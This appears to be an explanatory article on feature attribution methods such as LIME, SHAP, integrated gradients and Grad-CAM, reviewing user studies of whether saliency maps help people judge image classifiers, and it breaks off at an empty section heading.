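# Feature attributions and saliency maps in human decision-making experiments

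## Feature attributions and how their usefulness is tested

A feature attribution is a set of scores for one prediction of an AI model. Each score measures how much one feature of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph, a column in a table or a word in a review, contributed to the prediction. Attributions are among the most common tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine learning models understandable to the people who use or check them. Many accurate models, especially deep neural networks, are too complex for anyone to see why an input led to an output, so an attribution gives a short summary instead of the full calculation.

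Feature attributions are meant to help people decide whether to accept a model's prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has the flu. A short list beside the prediction shows that sneezing and headache counted towards flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can then use medical knowledge to accept the prediction or overrule it. Experiments on whether people can do this in practice have had mixed results. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of attributions for images and found that some attributions improved performance, but it was also common for them to have no effect or even make performance worse. The results varied by task.

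### What people see

An attribution for an image is usually shown as a saliency map, or heatmap, which overlays colour or shading on the pixels, strongest where the score is highest. Some displays instead leave the top-scoring regions visible and grey out the rest.

Attributions for a table row are usually shown as a bar chart with one bar per column. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) gave fraud analysts a screen with the model's risk score, a bar chart of attributions and a few sentences stating the main reasons.

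Colouring the words in a text can show their attributions. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) trained a model to predict what type of answer a question calls for. They coloured words red if they counted towards the prediction, blue if they counted against it and grey if they made no difference. As expected, "how many" counted towards a numeric answer, but "Charles" counted towards a yes/no answer because of an accident in the training data.

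All these scores describe the model. A long bar for missed payments means that the model's output depended on them, but it does not show whether missed payments matter to whether borrowers repay.

### LIME

LIME treats the model as a sealed box and needs only its inputs and outputs. The procedure starts by cutting the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The software then makes many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of pieces deleted or greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. Copies that stay close to the original get a large weight and copies that stray far from it a small one. The last step fits a simple linear model $g$ to these results, by minimising

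$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where $f(z)$ is the real model's output on a copy, $z'$ is the list of pieces still present in that copy and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness to the original input $x$. A cap on the number of pieces keeps the result short; Ribeiro and colleagues used ten patches for their image examples. The weights of the fitted linear model are the attributions.

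The approximation holds only near the input being explained. If the real model is highly nonlinear even there, no linear model will match it. The choice of pieces also limits what the explanation can show. For example, a model that labels any sepia photograph "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture, which greying out patches cannot reveal.

### SHAP

SHAP borrows a rule from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put features in the place of players. The calculation begins at a base value, the model's expected output when no feature is known, and measures how the output moves as features become known. A feature's contribution can depend on which others are already known, so the rule averages over every possible order. For a model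 with $d$ features, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is any subset of $F$ that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in expected output when $i$ is added to $S$, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

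Suppose a loan model uses two features, the applicant's income and record of missed payments. The predicted risk of default is 0.30 with neither feature known, 0.40 with only income known, 0.50 with only missed payments known, and 0.80 with both known.

| Order in which features become known | Income adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then missed payments | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Missed payments, then income | 0.30 | 0.20 |
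| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The base value and the two scores add up to the prediction: 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.80. The features raise the risk by 0.10 and 0.20 separately, but by 0.50 together. The extra 0.20 comes from their combination, and the rule splits it equally between them. A bar chart of the two scores doesn't show this split. If the bank left income out, the risk would fall by 0.30 (from 0.80 to 0.50), not by income's score of 0.20, and people do misread Shapley values.

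Lundberg and Lee justify the rule by proving that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores and the base value add up to the prediction, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Exact values take a lot of computation because the number of feature sets doubles with each feature and passes a million at twenty. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, Kernel SHAP, evaluates a sample of sets and fits a weighted linear regression much like LIME's, but its weights are derived from the theory, while LIME's are a matter of judgement.

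Shapley values are unique only for a given way of filling in missing inputs, because most models cannot run with a blank. To treat an applicant's income as unknown, for example, the software has to replace it with zero, the average, values from other applicants, or values from similar ones. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight such conventions, each of which yields its own Shapley values for the same prediction.

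### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the model's output changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. Used as an attribution, it fails wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature's attribution is zero even though it alone raised the output to 1.

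Integrated gradients avoids this by covering the whole route. The user picks a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The software moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$, computes the gradient at many points on the way, averages, and multiplies by the total change in each feature:

$$\text{score}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

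The scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 points are enough to bring the sum within 5% of that difference. Unlike LIME, the method needs access to the model's gradients.

Integrated gradients also has its own uniqueness proof, based on different conditions, and its results can differ from Shapley values. For example, suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the entire output of 1 to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the path from baseline to input. The Shapley rule assigns one half to each number, because neither raises the output until the other is present. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

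### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, image models whose layers scan a picture for patterns. A late layer of such a network holds a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where in the picture each pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from a chosen class, say "tiger cat", and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every cell of every map. Averaging those gradients over the $Z$ cells of map $A^k$ gives one weight for that map, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps with negative values set to zero:

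$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\max\Bigl(0,\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr).$$

The software then stretches the grid to the size of the picture. For the networks in the original work, the grid measured 14 by 14 cells, so the heatmap is a blurry patch that shows where the cat is but not whether its stripes or ears mattered. The heatmap also depends on the chosen class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, choosing "boxer" moves the patch to the dog. The method discards negative values, so the heatmap never shows evidence against the class.

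### Three arms

An experiment on attributions can assign people to up to three conditions, or arms. In the first, they decide without any AI. In the second, the AI-only arm, they see the AI's prediction without an explanation. In the third, they see the prediction and the attribution.

Suppose people get 70 of 100 cases right alone, 78 in the AI-only arm and 80 with the attribution added. A study with only the first and third arms would report a gain of ten cases from "explainable AI", although eight of the ten came from the prediction. Only the comparison between the AI-only and attribution arms isolates the attribution's effect, because nothing else differs between them. Müller describes a 2022 review by Schemmer and colleagues, covering many kinds of explanation, which found that people did better with explained AI than alone but found no added benefit over AI without explanations. The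 no-AI arm is still useful because it shows whether the AI helps at all.

Some studies separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction using a single group of participants. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design that reveals the prediction and the explanation in stages within one decision, so that each change of mind can be traced to one or the other.

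### Judging the case and judging the model

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, sorted the measures in 32 earlier papers and found that every one addressed one of three questions. For a loan officer assessing an applicant, these are whether the applicant will repay, what the model will predict, and whether the model's prediction is wrong.

Experimenters test the second question by forward simulation. Participants see an input, usually with its attribution, and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Predicting the model well does not by itself lead to better decisions, because a person may correctly predict that the model will reject an applicant without realizing that the rejection is a mistake.

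The other two questions, whether the prediction is correct and what the correct answer is, are equivalent when the task is yes-or-no and participants can see the prediction, since anyone who knows that "yes" is wrong knows that the answer is "no". They differ when there are ten bird species to choose from, because a participant who spots a wrong label still has nine candidates left.

Chen and colleagues argue that an attribution, which derives entirely from the model, can teach people about the model but cannot by itself reveal the true answer or the model's errors. To identify those, people also need their own knowledge of the task. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset where the patient's ID number happened to correlate with the diagnosis. An attribution that ranks the ID number first exposes the fault only to a reader who knows that ID numbers have nothing to do with disease.

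### Reliance

Accuracy alone may not show how an attribution affected people's judgement. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means doing neither.

The 78 and 80 correct decisions in the example above could have come about as follows. The AI is right on 80 of 100 yes/no cases, and rejecting its advice on any of the other 20 gives the correct answer.

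| | AI-only arm | AI with attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 68 (85%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 4 (20%) |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 80 |

Accuracy rose by two cases in the second arm, but detection of the AI's errors fell from 50% to 20%, so that arm is worse if the human is there to catch the AI's mistakes. People had become more compliant, which raises accuracy on average when the AI is right four times in five. They could have scored the same 80 by accepting every prediction unread. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the general point that people's accuracy converges on the AI's own as the share of advice they follow approaches 100%. For the same reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, does not accept higher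 accuracy as proof of appropriate reliance.

Real data can show a milder version of the pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The explanations were sentences rather than feature attributions, but results for both need to be split by whether the AI was right.

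A more precise measure of reliance also records people's answers before they see the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the correct answer and switches to the AI's wrong one. If the person and the AI agreed from the start, the final answer can't show whether the person relied on the AI. A simpler definition that uses only the final answer counts people as over-relying even if they would have made the same mistake alone.

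### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how closely an attribution reflects what the model used in its calculation. Plausibility is how closely it matches what a person would consider relevant, and so how convincing it looks. An attribution can be high in one and low in the other because a model may not use what people expect it to.

A faithful attribution looks implausible whenever the model relies on something odd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The word's implausibility was useful because it pointed to a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training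 data without defining it.

The reverse case is more dangerous. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction. The judge has reason to trust the prediction and no way to notice the mismatch.

They also describe a hypothetical heatmap over a text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would explain how the model made its predictions. Better decisions in a study therefore do not prove that an attribution is faithful. Asking people whether an attribution looks right does not prove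 it either, since that measures plausibility.

Researchers test faithfulness by changing the input and measuring the effect on the model's output. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the model's score changed, and compared the resulting ranking of patches with Grad-CAM's. The average rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean identical order. Guided backpropagation, an older gradient method, scored 0.168, so Grad-CAM did better but still left most of the ranking unexplained. Masking is also only a proxy for faithfulness. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), different proxies can support different conclusions, and how to measure faithfulness remains an open problem.

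Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, simulated the AI so that they knew exactly which stretch of each time-series chart determined its output. They assigned 200 participants to heatmaps that overlapped with the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the AI's output in 20 more trials (forward simulation). They were less accurate at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. Accuracy did not fall further between 70% and 55%, and there was no clear difference between 85% and 100%. Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show how having a heatmap compares with having none. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only some participants predicted the AI well above chance, and some who predicted it accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

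## Finding out what an image classifier relies on

Before anyone uses a classifier for decisions, a saliency map might reveal that it relies on a spurious cue and should not be used. Between 2016 and 2022, several teams tested whether people can detect this problem from saliency maps of convolutional networks. People clearly succeeded in the best-known test, but results were much weaker in later experiments with control groups and less obvious cues.

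### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, which they chose so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were correct. The two mistakes were a husky in snow, which the classifier labelled a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it labelled a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw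 the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent readers judged whether each student had named snow or the background as a feature the classifier might use.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

All the students saw the explanations second, so the change includes whatever they would have noticed anyway on a second look at the same ten pictures. Being asked the same questions again may also have made them suspect that their first answers were wrong. The experiment had no control group that answered twice without explanations, which would have separated these effects from the effect of LIME.

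The experiment also had no sound classifier for comparison, so trust could have fallen because explanations make people more suspicious of any model. The cue was also fairly easy to guess, since snow accounts for both mistakes and 12 students had mentioned it before they saw an explanation.

### Three tasks with control groups

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues repeated the husky test with separate groups and added two other tasks. They recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. After screening, they analysed responses from about 240 people per task, or about 30 in each of eight arms.

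Colin and colleagues used forward simulation instead of asking about trust. Participants studied five photographs with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones, and repeated this twice with fresh photographs. The experiment had eight arms. In six, the study photographs came with saliency maps, each arm using a different method. A seventh, AI-only arm had no maps. The eighth had maps that marked visually striking parts of the picture without using the network, to control for the possibility that any heatmap would make people pay closer attention. Nobody saw maps during the tests, so participants had to apply what they had learned.

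The first task used a classifier of huskies and wolves with the same kind of background bias. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by overall shape, so participants had to find finer differences, such as in the veins and edges. The third used a standard network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the two animal tasks, the network was wrong on half the photographs, so participants who named the animal they saw would predict its output correctly only half the time.

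The percentages below are averages over the three tests. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of a picture and averages their gradients. Occlusion covers parts of a picture and measures how far the network's score falls.

| Map on the study photographs | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (AI-only arm) | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map unrelated to the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
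| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

For huskies and wolves, participants who saw Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad maps did clearly better than those in the AI-only arm. Grad-CAM's gain of 20 percentage points is much better evidence than the original before-and-after comparison, and the participants were lay people instead of machine learning students. Unrelated maps did not help, so closer attention alone does not explain the gain.

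For leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients beat the AI-only arm, but the gains were smaller than for huskies, partly because people without maps already did fairly well. The plain gradient was among the weakest methods for huskies and tied for the best for leaves, so a method's success on one task doesn't reliably predict its success on another. Only SmoothGrad had a statistically clear benefit on both tasks.

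No method helped with the foxes, so Colin and colleagues compared the maps across the three tasks to find out why. They measured faithfulness by deleting the most highlighted pixels. The fox maps were not noticeably less faithful than the others, and across the tasks where maps did help, the more faithful methods tended to be slightly less useful. The fox maps weren't more visually complex either, judging by how well they compressed as image files.

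The results did match a measure of how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more alike they were, the less the maps helped, and the fox regions were very alike. Colin and colleagues conclude that a saliency map shows people where the important pixels are but not what about them matters. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, a participant learns that ears matter, but not whether the network responds to their width or to how pointed they are. For the huskies, the location was enough, because a highlight on the snow shows that the network is using the snow.

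This explanation is plausible, but three tasks can't establish it. The tasks also used different networks, some with simpler rules than others. The husky classifier had one strong bias for people to discover, while the fox network may have had no rule that anyone could learn from 15 photographs. Better faithfulness alone probably would not have solved the problem, since some participants in a 2026 experiment by Baer and colleagues could not predict the AI even with fully correct heatmaps.

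### Predicting the network's mistakes

A person who understands a classifier should be able to predict where it will fail. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Participants could study 12 similar examples, with the network's results, for each photograph. Half the participants also saw saliency maps on the examples. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the network's output score backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels. Each correct answer earned a bonus of £0.50.

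Participants who saw saliency maps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Showing the network's numerical scores for its top ten classes had no clear effect, and neither the maps nor the scores changed how confident participants felt.

Participants did much worse on photographs that the network got wrong. Even with maps, they were right on 43.8% of false negatives, where the network missed an animal, and 49.2% of false positives, where it detected an animal that wasn't there. Both are below the 50% expected from random guessing. The main problem seems to have been that participants trusted the network too much. Across both groups, they predicted that it would be correct 67.3% of the time, but it was correct on only 6 of the 14 photographs.

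People without maps appear to have scored even lower, so those figures do not mean that the maps did harm. The averages for both groups together were 36.7% for false negatives and 46.9% for false positives, which implies about 30% and 45% for people without maps. On photographs that the network got right, both groups would have scored about 79%. The gain from maps therefore seems to have come almost entirely from photographs that the network got wrong, where people most needed help, but it was too small to make them good at predicting those errors. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about individual types of outcome, because they did not fully balance the order of the tasks and included no photographs where the network correctly reported that the animal was absent.

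The maps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of the listed features were things a map can highlight, such as legs, tails and outlines, compared with 54.6% without. People without maps mentioned the background and colours more often. Focusing on the highlighted parts helps only if the network depends on them. A map may even lead people to overlook properties of the whole image that it cannot highlight, such as contrast and lighting.

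In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020), saliency maps made people worse at predicting an image classifier's errors. Participants saw a photograph that a network had misclassified, along with its correct label, and tried to pick the network's wrong label from five options. Those in the map condition also saw five saliency maps of the photograph, made with three methods. The two experiments included 150 Mechanical Turk workers in total.

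In the first experiment, workers picked the right option 81% of the time without maps and 73% with them. The two conditions used different photographs and most workers took part in both, so Shen and Huang ran a stricter version with 200 new photographs in both conditions and different workers in each. Accuracy was 73% without maps and 63% with them.

Shen and Huang also sorted the errors by their likely cause. The results of the stricter experiment for the four main causes were:

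| Likely cause of the error | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object resembles another class | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The setting suggests another class | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The network used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The network labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |

The two losses were statistically significant and the two gains were not. The loss on settings is surprising because a misleading background is the kind of cue that the husky experiment made famous. One photograph in the settings group showed a bathroom that the network had labelled "shower curtain" although no curtain was visible. The group had only 18 photographs, but the first experiment had a similar drop, from 75% to 54%.

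The experiment's design may explain part of the result. The four wrong options were random labels from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so the network's label was probably often the only one that resembled the picture. People could then do well by picking the closest match, and seeing five maps at once may have distracted them from doing so. Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may be too inaccurate, especially where the network fails, or that heatmaps are a poor format for this information. Their experiment could not separate these causes.

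Part of the difficulty is that a single map does not show how the output would change if part of the picture were missing. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided photographs into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that alone could keep the network's confidence at 90% or more of its original level. Ten patches or fewer were enough for about 80% of the photographs, and many photographs had more than one such set. For example, any one of three regions in a photograph of a goldfinch was enough for the network to identify the bird confidently. A map that highlights one of these regions can make it look essential even though the network could identify the bird without it.

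Shitole and colleagues therefore drew a graph that starts from several sufficient regions and shows how confidence falls as each patch is removed. In their study, 100 participants saw two partly covered versions of a photograph and guessed which one the network would classify more confidently. They were right significantly more often with the graphs than with ordinary saliency maps. The graphs have an advantage on this task because they already show the network's confidence on partly covered pictures. They might help less when people predict the network's output for a new photograph.

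### Recommending or rejecting a faulty model

Predicting a network's output is different from deciding whether to use it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and saliency maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. Some models were sound, and each of the others had one of four faults.

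Before turning to people, Adebayo and colleagues checked what the maps showed, mostly with networks trained to tell birds from dogs.

- For the spurious cue, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network then told empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy. Maps from 15 attribution methods highlighted the background, so this fault was visible.
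- For wrong training labels, they swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures. Maps of the mislabelled pictures looked much the same as maps from a correctly trained network, so they did not expose the fault.
- For damaged weights, they reset the network's layers to random values, starting from the top. Guided backpropagation and several related methods produced almost the same maps as before, even though the upper layers no longer held anything the network had learned.
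- For unfamiliar inputs, they compared networks trained on different kinds of picture. Some maps of a clothing photograph looked alike whether or not the network had ever trained on clothes.

Participants rejected the models with the last three faults, but mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong, and only slightly because of the maps. When the training labels were wrong, for example, the median ratings were 1, 2 and 1 for the study's three types of map, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model.

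The model with the spurious background received median ratings of 2, 2 and 3. The maps revealed the fault, and most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the picture they had expected. But many were not sure this was a reason to reject the model, and some recommended it anyway. Every participant saw maps, so the study cannot show whether ratings would have been higher without them. People also know what dogs look like, and they might depend more on maps in a field where they can't check the labels themselves.

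### When nobody has mentioned the cue

The students in the husky study had taken a machine learning course, and they saw two mistakes that suggested the classifier relied on snow. A tester in a company or hospital may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in a larger experiment, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They told participants about possible spurious cues in half of the conditions. Participants again rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier.

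One group saw only the model's predictions, and another also saw SmoothGrad maps. Two more groups had explanations that are not feature attributions. One of these groups had TCAV, which measures how much a concept the user names in advance, such as stripes, counts towards a class. The other had a ranking of the training pictures that most influenced the prediction. The median ratings were as follows.

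| Explanation | Sound model, not told of cues | Sound model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AI-only arm) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not heard about the cues, SmoothGrad maps lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, a drop that Adebayo and colleagues mark as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so this group did not reject the model. Telling people about the cues did not lower the SmoothGrad rating further. Only the informed TCAV group rejected the model, perhaps because TCAV gave them a direct score for the cue they had heard about. However, a median on a five-point scale is coarse and could hide differences in how many people firmly rejected the model.

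The team's tests on the maps themselves help explain the weak results. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on every picture of a child who had not reached puberty. The maps highlighted the tag or the stripes when a picture contained them, but did not reliably reveal the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

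A map can highlight a tag only in X-rays that have one, so a tester who inspects X-rays without tags won't see the cue in the maps. The faulty network's maps of these X-rays differed from a sound network's maps, but a tester who has only the faulty network can't make that comparison. To confirm a suspicion, the tester has to choose X-rays that contain the suspected cue and compute maps for the class that the cue predicts, and both steps require a good guess about the cue.

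The maps also gave false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to pictures for a network that did not use it, all four attribution methods still highlighted the tag to some extent. On a similarity scale where 1 means the map marked only the tag, the scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across the three sets of pictures. A tester could easily reject a sound model on this evidence.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score kinds of explanation on how well they detect unknown spurious cues, and argues more optimistically that some may be effective. But an explanation can contain evidence of a spurious cue without leading anyone to act on it, as happened with the background maps in the 2020 study.

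People can also misread which cue a map points to. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced TCAV. The captions were more reliable for some networks than for others. To find out whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, they removed the captions and checked whether its accuracy fell.

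Fifty Mechanical Turk workers then looked at saliency maps from two methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For a network trained on fully reliable captions, they thought the caption mattered more for recognising cabs, although the network mainly used the picture. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

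## Lay people checking labels of dogs, birds and faces

Someone who checks an AI's labels can see each label and only has to decide whether to accept it, not predict it. In 2020 and 2021, three teams tested whether saliency maps help lay people judge predictions about everyday things, dogs, birds and human faces. The maps rarely helped, and one kind made people clearly worse at judging dog breeds.

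### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people recruited online whether a convolutional network had labelled photographs correctly. Half the participants judged photographs from all of ImageNet and half judged only dogs, which the network had to sort into 120 breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence in it. What else they saw depended on their arm, each of which had at least 30 people per set of photographs:

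- The AI-only arm saw nothing more.
- One arm saw a Grad-CAM heatmap.
- Another saw a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small areas of the picture that best preserve the network's confidence in the label.
- A control arm saw a heatmap from a separate program that finds the most eye-catching object and has no access to the network being explained.
- The last arm saw the three training photographs with the same label that the network represented most similarly. These are examples, not feature attributions.

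Before each question, all participants also read a definition of the label and saw three typical photographs, so they did not need to know the breeds beforehand.

A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong labels, and a third were adversarial images, in which the researchers had changed the pixels very slightly to make the network mislabel them. Participants did not know which images were adversarial. After five practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 scored photographs. The table shows average accuracy over all photographs, then a breakdown for the dogs. The last column is an estimate from the published averages.

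| Shown with the label | ImageNet, all | Dogs, all | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: adversarial images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only (AI-only arm) | 72.4% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 41.7% | about 68% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% | 77.9% | 39.5% | about 65% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% | 79.0% | 32.5% | about 59% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the network | 72.1% | 61.7% | 71.2% | 46.2% | about 67% |
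| Three nearest training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% | 79.6% | 33.0% | about 58% |

On ImageNet, the heatmap arms did not differ significantly from one another, so heatmaps with information about the network had no detectable advantage over one that only marked the main object. People shown training photographs did significantly better than those shown either Grad-CAM or the unrelated heatmap. The photographs also helped with adversarial images, where people rejected 75% of the labels, about four percentage points more than in the AI-only arm.

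On dogs, people shown extremal perturbation or the training photographs were significantly less accurate than people in the AI-only arm. They accepted more labels of every kind, so they did slightly better when the network was right and much worse when it was wrong. People did worst on ordinary dog photographs that the network had mislabelled with at least 80% confidence. They rejected 26% of those labels in the AI-only arm, 20% with Grad-CAM and 15% with extremal perturbation.

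Two thirds of the labels in this experiment were wrong, far more than the network would normally produce. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also used participants' answers to estimate accuracy on photographs in their natural proportions, where most labels are right. On ImageNet, the AI-only arm would reach 84.8% and the best heatmap arm 88.8%, while a rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence would reach 80.8% without any human. On dogs, showing the nearest training photographs would be the best option at 82.9%, just ahead of the rule at 81.1%, and the AI-only and heatmap arms would fall below the rule. The training photographs ranked near the bottom on the experiment's mix of dogs but first on the natural mix, because they led people to accept more labels, which raises accuracy when most labels are right.

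Nguyen and colleagues attribute the poor results on dogs to lay people's lack of expertise. However, participants said before each question whether they already knew the category, and those in the AI-only arm were right 61.9% of the time on breeds they said they knew and 61.6% of the time on the others. Knowing a breed may not be enough to tell it from a similar one.

Eleven doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning also did the ImageNet task. The five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%, and the six who saw training photographs averaged 76.7%. These groups are very small, and none of the experts worked without an explanation, so the comparison can't show whether Grad-CAM helped or harmed them.

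### Automatic scores for heatmaps

Developers often score heatmaps automatically because human experiments are slow. Nguyen and colleagues checked three common scores, all of which compare the heatmap with a box a person drew around the object. The first is whether the heatmap's strongest point falls inside the box. The second is how much the highlighted area and the box overlap, and the third counts a heatmap as correct if that overlap exceeds half.

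The scores barely predicted whether people judged the label correctly. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22, out of a maximum of 1, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbation on both sets. This is unsurprising, since people can already see where the dog is. The scores measure a kind of plausibility, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a better measure of faithfulness would predict human accuracy. The comparison also covered only photographs that the network had labelled correctly, so it did not test whether the scores predict how well people catch errors.

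### Choosing between unnamed birds

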